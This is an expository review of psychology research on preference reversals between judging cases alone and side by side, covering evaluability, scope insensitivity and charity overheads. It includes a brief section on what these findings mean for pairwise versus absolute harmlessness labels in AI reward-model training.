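# Judging moral cases alone or side by side, and what this means for pairwise preference labels

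## Judging one case alone and judging two side by side

A person can judge a moral case by itself or next to another case. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have found pairs of cases that people rank one way when they see both and the opposite way when they see each alone. This research began with money, jobs and consumer goods and later spread to punishment, blame and medical ethics. It is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because developers train AI models partly on people's judgments of which answers do harm.

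Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992), in *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions*, gave the original demonstration. Their participants read about a dispute between two neighbours over a vacant lot between their houses. The neighbours had to split either the proceeds of a sale or a tax bill. Each participant took the side of one homeowner and judged possible settlements, among them these two:

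- $600 for yourself and $800 for your neighbour
- $500 for yourself and $500 for your neighbour

When participants saw the two settlements together and said which was more acceptable, 75% picked the unequal one. But when they rated settlements one at a time for acceptability, 71% rated the equal split higher. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports these percentages. The psychologist Christopher Hsee wrote this review with the three researchers who wrote the original study.

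The unequal settlement pays the participant $100 more but puts the neighbour $200 ahead. Bazerman and colleagues concluded that people judging a single outcome care a great deal about how they fare relative to the other person, while people choosing between outcomes care more about their own payoff. Part of the reason may be evaluability, meaning how easily a person can tell, without a comparison, whether a feature's value is good or bad.

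### What counts as a reversal

In *joint evaluation* a person judges two or more cases presented together, while in *separate evaluation* they judge one case alone. A judgment's *evaluation mode* is whether it was made jointly or separately. A *joint-separate reversal* occurs when case A ranks above case B in one mode and below it in the other.

A preference reversal requires the two cases to switch order between separate and joint evaluation. Suppose people who see both cases clearly prefer A, but the groups who see one case each give A and B the same score. The preference has disappeared without reversing, and Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, explicitly distinguishes such results from reversals. It is also not a reversal if both cases look worse in joint evaluation but keep their order.

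Hsee also gave a way to test for the effect. The difficulty is that the people in joint evaluation score both cases, while in separate evaluation one group scores A and another group scores B. His statistic compares the gap between the cases in one mode with the gap in the other:

t = [(JA − JB) − (SA − SB)] / √(vJ/nJ + vA/nA + vB/nB)

JA and JB are the mean scores for the two cases in joint evaluation, and SA and SB are the means in separate evaluation. Each v is a variance and each n a number of people, for the joint group and the two separate groups. A large t, positive or negative, means that the gap between A and B differed between joint and separate evaluation. A strong preference that shrinks to nothing can also produce a large t, so a reader has to check the direction of each gap to see whether the preference reversed.

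In one of Hsee's experiments, 116 students imagined shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay more for the bigger, torn one, and that difference was very clear (t = 7.11). Among students who saw only one, the like-new dictionary drew higher offers (t = 1.69, p = 0.1). The experiment gives strong evidence that seeing the dictionaries together or separately changed the gap between the offers (t = 4.56 for the reversal), but much weaker evidence that students valued the smaller dictionary more when they saw only one.

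Wong and Feldman (2025) found the effect of mode again in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, when they reran another of Hsee's experiments as part of a study with 896 American participants. People set salaries for one or both of two job applicants, one with more programming experience and the other with better grades. The results supported the prediction that people who see both applicants give more weight to experience, relative to grades, than people who see only one. However, this shift in weight can occur without reversing the ranking of the applicants.

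### Cases in sequence

Few judgments in ordinary life are purely joint or purely separate, so Hsee and colleagues treat the two modes as ends of a continuum. Their example is a home buyer who views several houses on the market, rejects them all, and then considers new houses one by one as owners list them. The buyer now decides on one house at a time but still remembers the earlier ones. In a study, evaluation is purely separate only if each person sees a single case. When the same person judges several cases in turn, which researchers often call *sequential evaluation*, the judgments are partly comparative.

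The same people seem to have rated both settlements in the neighbour study, since the study could not otherwise report that 71% of people rated one above the other. So the most famous figure for "separate" judgment in this literature comes from people who could have remembered one settlement while rating the other. If anything, this makes the result more impressive, because that memory should have pulled their ratings towards the ranking they gave in joint evaluation.

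In *Reluctance to Downplay Harm*, Geiser, Silver and Small (2022) tested how much an earlier case can affect judgment of a later one. They asked 1,168 people to recommend punishments, on a scale from 0 to 10, for sexual misconduct by the comedian Louis C.K. and by the film producer Harvey Weinstein. They treated C.K.'s misconduct as less serious and varied which case came first.

| Order of judgment | C.K. | Weinstein | Gap | Same score for both |
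|---|---|---|---|---|
| C.K. first | 4.9 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 6% |
| Weinstein first | 5.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 | 17% |

Weinstein's score hardly depended on the order, but C.K.'s rose by 0.6 when people had just judged Weinstein. Geiser and colleagues suggest this happens because people dislike rating a wrong as less bad than the one before it, since doing so can look like making light of it. The later paper *Reluctance to Downplay* extends the work to seven experiments with 6,075 American adults. It also finds that people readily condemn a worse act more than the milder one before it, but often condemn a milder act just as strongly as the worse one before it. So ratings given in sequence depend partly on the order of the cases, which can't happen when each person sees only one.

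A pure design can show that the average scores reversed but not how many individuals would have reversed, because nobody in separate evaluation ranks the two cases. In the dictionary experiment, for example, the averages reversed without any student giving contradictory answers.

In a 1999 experiment by Michael Birnbaum, one group judged how large the number 9 is and another group judged 221, and 9 got the higher rating. Nobody shown both numbers would call 9 the larger, so this meets the definition of a joint-separate reversal, but it can hardly reflect what anyone believes about numbers. A natural explanation is that people compare each number with similar ones, so 9 seems large among single digits and 221 seems small among three-digit numbers. But Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, traced the result to the original 1-to-10 answer scale and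 the task instructions.

Moral ratings can go wrong in a similar way. Across nine experiments in *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (2026), people seemed to judge a humiliating prank to be as immoral as a war crime involving murder, or even worse. The result disappeared when they used magnitude estimation, scoring each act against a stated moral benchmark. A better scale may not fully explain this, since a benchmark also gives the rater a second case to compare with. But the experiments are a good reason to ask whether any reversal found with ratings reflects a change in how people view the cases or only in how they use the numbers.

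### Evaluation mode and response scale

The *response scale* is the form of the answer, such as a choice, a rating from 1 to 10 or a sum of money. It is separate from the mode, which is the number of cases in view. The decision researchers William Goldstein and Hillel Einhorn distinguished the two in 1987, calling the mode the "response method" and the scale the "worth scale". The distinction is easy to overlook because mode and scale tend to change together in practice.

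| | Answer: a score or sum for each case | Answer: a choice between cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate evaluation** | Rate one settlement; price one dictionary | Not possible, as there is nothing to choose between |
| **Joint evaluation** | See both dictionaries and price each | See both settlements and pick one |

The neighbour study compares the top left of the table with the bottom right. Participants who chose between settlements saw a second settlement, and they also picked an option instead of giving a rating. Either difference, or both together, might have produced the reversal. Hsee and colleagues call choice a special case of joint evaluation, because nobody can choose between two cases without seeing both.

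Older research on gambling has the same ambiguity. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had people choose between bets and then price them one at a time. People often choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize, yet put a higher price on one with a poor chance of a large prize. Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed this to the kind of answer people had to give. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to be won and adjusts downward, whereas someone choosing has no such starting point. On this account the conflict comes from the response scale, even though people also went from comparing bets to judging them one at a time. *Expression Theory and the measurement of apparently labile values*, which develops Goldstein and Einhorn's work, shows how a person with stable preferences could choose A over B and still rate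 B as more attractive, because each scale expresses the preference differently.

To isolate the effect of mode, an experimenter has to keep the scale fixed and compare the cells in the left-hand column. The dictionary experiment kept the scale fixed by having every student answer with a price. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) also used a single scale, but for a moral question. Participants rated how ethical it was to fund programmes for an invented cancer. In each pair, one programme saved a larger share of patients and the other spared them a painful or unpleasant symptom. People who saw the programmes in pairs rated the more effective one as more ethical, by about half a standard deviation. People who saw them one after another rated the two kinds almost identically.

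This is clean evidence that evaluation mode affects a moral judgment, but it doesn't show a strict reversal, because the second group had no preference to reverse. About half the original participants failed a comprehension check, leaving 126 for the main analysis, though including everyone gave much the same result. Lemli and Landy point out that sequential evaluation already allows some comparison, so the effect might have been larger if each person had seen only one programme.

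Findings conflict for the bottom row, where both cases stay in view and only the way people answer changes. In a 1997 experiment by Stephen Nowlis and Itamar Simonson, shoppers choosing among products favoured a cheap Goldstar microwave oven, while others who saw the same products and rated their intention to buy favoured a more expensive Panasonic. But when Lemli and Landy showed people pairs of cancer programmes, the results were much the same whether people chose or rated. In one study, participants favoured the more effective programme in 57% of pairs when choosing and 62% when rating; in another, the figures were 46% and 42%. The samples were too small to rule out a modest difference.

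Lemli and Landy also tried a third kind of question, asking people to fill in the survival rate that would make two programmes equally ethical. In the first study, the answers implied a preference for the more effective programme 85% of the time, compared with 60% for choosing and rating combined. So the way people are asked to answer can affect their moral judgments even when choosing and rating agree. A reversal between choosing from a pair and rating one case alone therefore doesn't show by itself that the comparison caused it.

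### Two formats for AI training data

AI developers collect moral judgments in both of these ways. A *rater* may be a person or a model standing in for one. In one format, the rater sees two AI responses to a request and picks the less harmful, and this preference is recorded as a *pairwise label*. In the other, the rater sees one response and gives it an *absolute rating*, a score or category on a fixed scale. Both formats can be used to judge *harmlessness*, which is whether a response avoids doing or assisting harm. Developers can use either to train a *reward model*, which gives responses numerical scores. The pairwise label belongs in the bottom right of the table above and the absolute rating in the top left. If raters weigh harms differently when a second response is in view, the choice of format could change which responses a model learns to treat as harmful, even with the same raters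 and written instructions. A disagreement between the formats would also be hard to trace to its cause, because the response scale changes along with the mode, and a rater who scores one response after another is doing sequential evaluation, with the earlier responses still in mind.

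## Why comparison changes which features count

Someone who sees only the larger music dictionary probably doesn't know whether 20,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. Hsee based the *evaluability hypothesis* on this difference, proposing that a comparison mostly helps people judge features that are hard to judge alone. People therefore price the dictionary by its cover in separate evaluation and take the number of entries into account only in joint evaluation.

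The hypothesis assumes that people care about the feature and know whether more of it is better or worse. Suppose two business school applicants are identical except that one scored 610 on the admissions test and the other 590. Anyone who sees both will favour the applicant with the 610. If each person sees only one applicant, whether the one with the 610 still gets a better rating depends on what people know about the test.

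### What people know about a feature

Hsee and colleagues describe three states of knowledge. Each gives a different shape when ratings are plotted against scores:

- People who know only that higher is better can't tell whether any particular score is good. They rate every score as roughly neutral, so the line is flat.
- People who know the neutral point, such as the average score, rate everything above it as good and everything below it as bad. The line is a step. If the average is 600, the two applicants get different ratings, but if it is 500 they both just look good.
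- People who know the best and worst possible scores can place any score between them, so the line slopes upward. The slope is steeper when the range is narrow. Twenty points count for more if scores run from 550 to 650 than if they run from 400 to 800.

Real judgments are less clear-cut because people guess at what they don't know. Someone who has never heard of the test will still suspect that a score of zero is bad.

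To check these shapes, Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate the college potential of Jane, an imaginary foreign applicant, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). Each student saw one score on an unfamiliar exam, with one of three amounts of information about the exam.

| What students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
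| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst is 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

When judges had no information about the distribution of scores, their ratings of the lowest and highest scores differed by only 0.7 points, and the differences were not statistically significant. When they knew the average, they rated 1,200 and 1,300 differently but made little distinction between scores on the same side of the average. When they knew the range, their ratings spread over more than five points. How much an exam score affects a judge's rating can therefore depend on what the judge knows about other scores.

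Evaluability depends on the judge as well as the feature. People can also understand a feature without being able to evaluate it. A traveller knows what $50 is, but may not know whether it is a good price for a hotel room in an unfamiliar country. Features with only two possible values, such as broken or intact, are usually easy to evaluate, because a person who sees one value knows the alternative. Lemli and Landy observe that in consumer research the feature people can judge alone is often a quality, while the one that needs a comparison is almost always a number. If moral cases work the same way, the fact that someone lied should be easier to judge alone than the amount of damage the lie did.

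### A weighted sum

A simple sum shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a case has one feature that is hard to judge alone, with value *h*, and one that is easy, with value *e*. A person's overall evaluation is

V = (w_h × h) + (w_e × e)

where w_h and w_e are the weights the two features receive. A weight near zero corresponds to the flat line above, since changing the feature then hardly changes the rating. The hypothesis amounts to saying that w_h is small in separate evaluation and larger in joint evaluation, while w_e changes much less.

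Now take two job applicants, with made-up values. One scores 9 for experience, which is hard to judge, and 4 for grades, which are easy. The other scores 3 for experience and 8 for grades. Keep the weight on grades at 0.6 and raise the weight on experience. All the numbers in this table are illustrative:

| Weight on experience | Experienced applicant | Applicant with better grades | Who ranks higher |
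|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (separate evaluation) | 1.8 + 2.4 = 4.2 | 0.6 + 4.8 = 5.4 | Better grades |
| 0.3 | 2.7 + 2.4 = 5.1 | 0.9 + 4.8 = 5.7 | Better grades |
| 0.4 | 3.6 + 2.4 = 6.0 | 1.2 + 4.8 = 6.0 | Tie |
| 0.5 (joint evaluation) | 4.5 + 2.4 = 6.9 | 1.5 + 4.8 = 6.3 | Experienced |

The experienced applicant leads by 6 on experience and trails by 4 on grades, so the ranking flips once w_h is more than two-thirds of w_e. If a comparison only raises w_h from 0.2 to 0.3, the gap halves but the order stays the same. So making the hard feature easier to evaluate reverses the ranking only if that feature also matters enough, or differs enough between the cases, to outweigh the easy one.

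### Turning the reversal on and off

In the original version of the hiring experiment that Wong and Feldman reran, 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago set salaries for programmers who would work in a special language called KY. One applicant had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9.

| | 70 programs, grades 3.0 | 10 programs, grades 4.9 |
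|---|---|---|
| **Separate evaluation** | $26,800 | $32,700 |
| **Joint evaluation** | $33,200 | $31,200 |

Hsee also asked the students in separate evaluation to rate, from 1 to 4, how clearly they understood what each figure meant. Their ratings averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for KY programs. These ratings give a reason to call the number of KY programs "hard to evaluate" other than the fact that people ignored it. Both features were numbers, so the result can't be explained only by a difference between numbers and features like a torn cover.

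In the original study, the preference for better grades in separate evaluation was very clear (t = 5.50), but the preference for experience in joint evaluation was much less clear (t = 1.65, p = 0.1). In the new study by Wong and Feldman, the preference for experience in joint evaluation disappeared. On an 11-point salary scale, people who saw one applicant gave the experienced one 3.89 and the one with better grades 4.94. People who saw both gave them 4.80 and 4.90. Comparison raised the experienced applicant's score by almost a point and barely changed the other's, as the hypothesis predicts about the weights. This made the scores nearly equal but did not reverse the preference. Wong and Feldman suspect that preferences about such applicants have changed since the 1990s, though the unfamiliar 5-point grade scale might also have confused people.

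A stronger test is to change what people know and see whether the reversal appears or disappears. Hsee did this first with two televisions. One had a clarity rating of 90 and a warranty rating of 9, and the other had 40 and 18. When the 98 students knew only that higher ratings were better, they offered more for the clearer television in both modes, though the difference in separate evaluation was not significant. Hsee then told them that the warranty rating was a number of months. Students who saw both sets still offered more for the clearer one, but those who saw one set now offered more for the longer warranty. The evidence for that last preference is weak (t = 1.56, p = 0.12), although the difference between modes was clear.

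By contrast, the CD-changer experiment removed a reversal. The two machines differed in how many discs they held and in their "total harmonic distortion", a measure of sound quality on which lower is better. Few of the 202 students could have known whether 0.01% distortion was good, so Hsee told half of them that most machines on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%.

| | 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | 20 discs, 0.01% distortion |
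|---|---|---|
| **Range unknown: separate evaluation** | $212 | $256 |
| **Range unknown: joint evaluation** | $228 | $204 |
| **Range known: separate evaluation** | $222 | $177 |
| **Range known: joint evaluation** | $222 | $186 |

Preferences reversed significantly between joint and separate evaluation when students weren't told the range of sound quality on the market (t = 3.32). When they were told, they offered more for the better-sounding machine in both modes. The sentence giving the range lowered the average offer for the 20-disc machine in separate evaluation by $79, because students could now see that its sound was near the bottom of the market. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, since the machines and the question stayed the same. It also suggests that raters who know how bad responses can get would depend less on seeing a second response, although the experiment didn't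 test judgments of harm.

Evaluability is not the only mechanism that could produce these reversals, as Hsee acknowledges. Another is that each extra dollar usually matters less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of money is its square root. In the neighbour dispute, $500 and $600 are then worth 22.4 and 24.5 when people judge each alone, a gap of only 2.1. But someone comparing the settlements may evaluate the $100 difference directly, which is worth 10. The difference in the participant's own payoff then counts almost five times as much, even if everyone knows what $600 is worth. The neighbour's $200 lead is measured from zero in both modes, so its impact doesn't change. This mechanism could well contribute to the neighbour result. It is harder to see how it would explain the CD changer result, where information about the range removed the reversal.

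Hsee and colleagues also use evaluability to explain a more morally relevant example, a 1993 voting study by Lowenthal. One candidate would create 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction, and the other would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. People voted for the convicted candidate when they saw both, but rated the clean one higher when they saw each separately. A conviction looks bad on its own, but most people don't know how many jobs a politician ought to create. The switch from voting to rating might also have contributed to the reversal.

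### When less looks better

If features that are easy to judge dominate when people rate options separately, people might give a higher rating to something that is plainly worse. Hsee (1998) tested this in *Less Is Better* with ice cream and dinnerware. One vendor put 8 ounces of ice cream in a 10-ounce cup, and another heaped 7 ounces into a 5-ounce cup. In the dinnerware experiment, one set had 24 pieces, all intact, and the other had 40 pieces, made up of the same 24, seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones.

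| Average offer | Larger option | Smaller option |
|---|---|---|
| **Ice cream: separate evaluation** | $1.66 | $2.26 |
| **Ice cream: joint evaluation** | $1.85 | $1.56 |
| **Dinnerware: separate evaluation** | $23.25 | $32.69 |
| **Dinnerware: joint evaluation** | $32.03 | $29.70 |

All four differences were statistically significant. People who saw only one serving seem to have judged the ice cream against its cup because they had nothing better to compare it with. A further experiment used life-size drawings without measurements to compare an overfilled cup with a larger cup filled exactly to the top. People who evaluated the cups separately still valued the overfilled one more, so the effect doesn't require a serving that looks stingy. Hsee expects the effect to be weaker among people in the ice cream business, who know what 8 ounces is worth. He also points out that nobody knowingly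 preferred less ice cream, since the people who offered more for the smaller option had never seen the larger one.

In another of these experiments, 83 students imagined a friend giving them a present. Those given a $45 scarf, from a shop whose scarves cost $5 to $50, rated the friend more generous (5.63 out of 6 on average) than those given a $55 coat, from a shop whose coats cost $50 to $500 (5.00). Every student knew the relevant price range. Knowing the range had corrected the judgments of the CD changers, but both machines shared one range, while each gift had its own. Knowing how a case ranks among others of its kind can therefore mislead people about how it compares with cases of another kind, a possibility that also matters for judgments of punishment.

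Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated three of the experiments with 403 participants in a preregistered study, *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations. The joint-evaluation figures for the original and the replication use slightly different formulas, so they are only roughly comparable.

| | Smaller option favoured in separate evaluation: original | Replication | Larger option favoured in joint evaluation: original | Replication |
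|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scarf and coat** | 0.70 | 0.99 | Not tested | Not tested |
| **Ice cream** | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| **Dinnerware** | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The surprising result, that the smaller option is valued more when each is judged alone, replicated in all three experiments. The expected result, that people who see both options will pay more for the larger, was weaker, and for dinnerware it was indistinguishable from zero. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk about this replication at the SIPS psychology conference in Budapest, suggests that this pattern may undermine the proposed mechanism.

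That conclusion goes a little far. The hypothesis predicts a change in relative weight, and the dinnerware results do show one, from a strong preference for the smaller set to almost no preference. Still, the near tie is hard to explain, because people looking at both lists could see that the larger set contained everything in the smaller one. If they wouldn't pay more for it, perhaps the broken pieces bothered them for reasons unrelated to how hard it is to judge 31 pieces. The hiring replication also found a solid effect in separate evaluation and a near tie in joint evaluation. Together, the two results support a shift in weights more than full reversals.

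### A general theory, and a different reason

In *General Evaluability Theory*, Hsee and Zhang (2010) moved from reversals to the broader question of when people react differently to different values of something they care about, such as income or temperature. The theory has three factors: the evaluation mode, how much the person knows about the feature (as in the exam and CD-changer experiments), and whether people have a built-in sense of the feature or have to learn what counts as good. People can tell that a room is freezing without comparing it to another room, but most people would need some help to judge the size of a diamond.

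These factors can substitute for one another, so evaluation mode should matter most when people lack both knowledge and a built-in sense. The theory also covers mistaken predictions about how people will react to different values. In an example of this from Hsee's earlier work, a novelist asks a critic to read two versions of a book and pick one. The critic compares them, but readers will see only the published version, so they might have enjoyed the rejected one more even if they share the critic's tastes.

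Changes in the weight people give each feature don't easily explain some reversals. In one experiment in *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, 273 people rated how likely they would be to buy candy from students who were raising money. Among people who saw only one student, ratings were slightly higher for the student closer to the fundraising goal (5.78 against 5.33). People who saw both students gave higher ratings to the one farther away (5.90 against 4.73). This is a full reversal on the same response scale, and both differences were significant. But the students differed only in their distance from the goal, and raising the weight on a single feature can't turn an advantage into a disadvantage. Weights can explain the reversal only if distance stands for two things, perhaps the satisfaction of finishing something and the student's need for help. Seeing both students might then make need more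 noticeable, or make it harder to defend helping the student who needs it less.

In 2019, Li and Hsee distinguished a feature's evaluability from its *justifiability*, which is whether a person can defend relying on it. An employer may find an applicant's looks very easy to judge but have no good reason to use them. Comparison could then reduce the influence of looks, because choosing the better-looking applicant over a more qualified one is hard to excuse when the employer sees both. Evaluability alone does not explain why comparison would reduce the influence of a feature that is easy to judge.

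Hsee had already used a similar idea, "elastic justification", in 1996. People more readily give in to considerations they can't justify when it is unclear what they ought to do, and this is less clear when they judge options separately. He applied the idea to a 1993 study by Julie Irwin and colleagues, in which people valued a better video recorder more than cleaner air in Denver when they judged each separately, but valued the cleaner air more when they compared the two. Hsee and colleagues suggest that people may feel selfish choosing a small benefit for themselves at the expense of a whole city. Max Bazerman and colleagues offered a related account, based on the difference between what people want and what they think they should want.

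Background information should help remove a reversal caused by evaluability, as it did with the CD changers. But if the cause is justifiability, telling people how polluted cities usually are might do nothing, because they never doubted that clean air mattered more.

### Effects of the response scale

The older *compatibility principle* concerns the response scale rather than whether options are judged alone or side by side. A feature gets more weight when it matches the scale on which people respond. A bet's prize and its selling price are both sums of money, so people who name a price give too much weight to the prize. This is the standard explanation for Lichtenstein and Slovic's finding that people's choices between bets can conflict with the prices they set for them.

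According to the *prominence principle*, people give the most important feature more weight when they choose between two options than when they fill in a missing value to make the options equal. Hsee and colleagues illustrate this with a 1988 study by Amos Tversky and colleagues about two applicants for an engineering job. One applicant scored 86 for technical skill and 76 for human relations, and the other scored 78 and 91. Most people chose the applicant with the higher technical score. But when others filled in a missing score, their answers usually implied a preference for the applicant who was better at human relations.

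In Lemli and Landy's study of cancer programmes, people favoured the more effective programme more often when they filled in survival rates than when they chose or rated programmes. This result seems to contradict prominence, if survival is the most important feature. It fits compatibility better, since the missing value was itself a survival rate.

Neither principle can explain the hiring or CD-changer results, because people named sums of money in both modes. Evaluability doesn't explain why shoppers looking at the same microwave ovens chose one but rated another higher. A rater comparing two AI responses might give more weight to the gravest harm because the second response makes the size of that harm clearer, or because the task is to choose a response rather than rate each one.

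Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien (2004), in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, tried to separate these effects. They used bets that offered either a small chance of a large prize or a better chance of a small one. They varied both the evaluation mode (separately or in pairs) and the response (choosing a bet to play or naming a minimum selling price). People favoured the long shots when they evaluated bets separately and the safer bets when they saw pairs, whether they were choosing or pricing. When the evaluation mode was held constant, the classic conflict between choosing and pricing disappeared. The "separate" choices can't have been strictly separate, but the result still suggests that evaluation mode caused much of what researchers had attributed to the response scale.

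Later evidence makes this less certain. López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024), in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, had 325 people in Madrid and Montpellier choose between bets and price them. One pair offered a 29-in-30 chance of €8 and a 10-in-30 chance of €24. If people choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher because they forget the other bet while pricing, a reminder should make these reversals less common. One group therefore drew each bet and wrote down their answers. They reversed in 19% of pairs, compared with 14% in the group without notes, a statistically significant difference and the opposite of the predicted effect. Putting a 40-second arithmetic task between the decisions made no significant difference.

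A note about a bet is a weaker prompt than a bet shown on the screen, which may partly explain why the two studies' results differ. But López-Pérez and Spiegelman also cite an eye-tracking experiment by Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Alexander Ritschel that displayed an alternative bet during pricing. People who paid attention to it lowered their price for the long shot, but not enough to measurably change the rate of reversals.

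López-Pérez and Spiegelman suspect that comparisons help only when they are simple. Someone pricing a one-in-three chance of €24 would learn a lot from seeing a two-in-three chance of the same prize, because the bet with better odds must be worth more. Seeing an almost certain €8 would help much less, because the person would still have to decide whether the extra certainty makes up for a prize that is €16 smaller.

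## Numbers of victims in isolated and comparative judgment

Most people would agree that an accident that kills 200,000 birds is worse than one that kills 2,000. But people who hear about only one of the accidents may react about as strongly to 2,000 deaths as to 200,000. This is called *insensitivity to number*, or scope insensitivity. The best-known example comes from a survey paid for by an oil company.

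After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Exxon expected the authorities to base part of their damages claim on a survey asking what people would pay to protect nature. It hired a group at the Research Triangle Institute to study whether such surveys work. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues questioned people at two shopping malls about waterfowl that die in uncovered ponds of waste oil. Respondents named the most their household would pay each year, through higher prices, to cover the ponds with wire nets. Each person saw one of three figures for the number of birds that die.

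| Birds saved per year | Share of the 8.5 million birds on the migration route, as worded in the survey | Average offer | Median offer | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | "much less than 1 percent" | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | "less than 1 percent" | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | "about 2 percent" | $88 | $25 | 281 |

The average offer was only 10% higher for saving a hundred times as many birds, and none of the differences were statistically significant. That works out to 4 cents per bird in the first group and less than 0.05 cents per bird in the last.

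A simple explanation is evaluability, since few people know how many dead birds would be a lot. The percentages may not have helped, because all three were close to zero and made the problem look small. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, put more weight on emotion, suggesting that people answer such questions from their feelings about the victims, and a bird drowning in oil is equally upsetting in all three versions. A rater scoring a single AI response that puts thousands of people at risk might have the same difficulty.

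Respondents may also have meant what they said. *The Case for Diminishing Marginal Existence Values* explores the idea that each additional unit of nature is worth less to people than the one before. But if so, the first 2,000 birds would be worth about $80 to a household and the next 198,000 only about $8, which is a very steep drop when the whole population is 8.5 million birds.

The bird survey is also only one of many results. The economist Richard Carson, in *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, counts more than 30 tests of sensitivity to amount that used separate groups, although critics had said there were few. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked about oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, and the results of their main analysis were ambiguous about whether responses depended on the size of the spill.

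### One person, several amounts

Frederick and Fischhoff (1998), in *Scope (in)sensitivity in elicited valuations*, found that people were more sensitive to amount when they each judged several amounts. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* (Erlandsson, 2021) describes an experiment that Hsee and three colleagues published in 2013. People who saw one number offered no more to save 200 polar bears than to save 100, but those who saw both, in joint evaluation, offered almost twice as much for the 200.

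People who see both numbers may offer more for the larger one partly because they guess what the experimenter wants. Someone who offers $80 to save 2,000 birds, and is then asked about 200,000, can see what the researcher has changed. Offering $80 again might look careless, so the person may name a higher figure without caring any more than before. This is hard to rule out, because showing people both numbers makes them easier to judge but also reveals what the study is about.

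People can be insensitive to scope even when they judge both options. *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999) tested whether people would pay more to protect a broad set of species than to protect part of it. Separate groups were willing to pay more for the broad set, but when the same people valued both, their answers failed the test.

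### A large share of a small group

People can also judge a number of victims against the size of the group the victims belong to. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues found that people thought a programme saving a fixed number of lives did more good when fewer lives were at risk overall. They called this "psychophysical numbing", by analogy with the way a small change in brightness is harder to notice in a bright room.

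This could lead people to prefer saving fewer lives. Suppose, for illustration, that how bad a death toll feels is proportional to its square root. One programme saves 4,500 of 11,000 people, and another saves 9,000 of 250,000.

| | Smaller group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| **Deaths without the programme** | 11,000 (feels like 104.9) | 250,000 (feels like 500.0) |
| **Deaths with the programme** | 6,500 (feels like 80.6) | 241,000 (feels like 490.9) |
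| **Lives saved** | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| **Share saved** | 41% | 3.6% |
| **Felt benefit** | 24.3 | 9.1 |

The second programme saves twice as many people but feels less than half as worthwhile. It would have to save about 23,700 people to feel as worthwhile as the first.

Jonathan Baron gave a different explanation in *Confusion of relative and absolute risk in valuation* (1997). He found that people would pay less for insurance against a disease when more of its victims were incurable, even though the number cured stayed the same. He suggested that people confuse the proportion saved with the number saved. That would be an error about quantities, whereas numbing concerns how strongly people feel about them.

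Evidence for the original effect is mixed. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, tried to replicate the first two studies by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues. Three attempts at the first study found the opposite effect, in which people valued the same number of lives more when more were at risk.

Erlandsson did find a strong preference for saving a large share of the people in need. The experiments used the same 0-to-100 rating scale for isolated and comparative judgments. Participants read about hypothetical medical projects that each cost $100,000. One project would treat all four patients who needed help, and the other would treat six out of 100.

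| Average rating | Treats 4 of 4 | Treats 6 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate evaluation** | 73 | 44 |
| **Joint evaluation** | 80 | 63 |

Judging the projects side by side shrank the gap from 29 points to 16, mostly by raising the rating of the project that treated more people. But even then, people gave the higher rating to the project that treated fewer. A second study, with four out of five patients instead of four out of four, gave a similar result. So people remain somewhat insensitive to number when they compare projects, at least when the numbers are as close as four and six. When participants had to choose a project, the preference for the larger share disappeared. In the first study, 33 people chose to treat four patients and 38 chose to treat six.

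### Charity overheads and lives saved

Donors often look at the share of their money that a charity spends on administration. This share is fairly easy to judge alone because it must fall between 0% and 100%, whereas few people know how many lives a good charity saves for $1,000. Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014), in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, asked 94 Americans how much they would hypothetically give to one or both of two charities.

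| Average donation | $600 of each $1,000 on administration, 5 lives saved | $50 of each $1,000 on administration, 2 lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate evaluation** | $156 | $254 |
| **Joint evaluation** | $310 | $102 |

This is a full reversal, and both differences were significant. People who saw both charities could give at most $500 in total, so the second charity may have received less because the two shared a budget. But that doesn't explain why people gave three times as much to the charity with the higher overhead.

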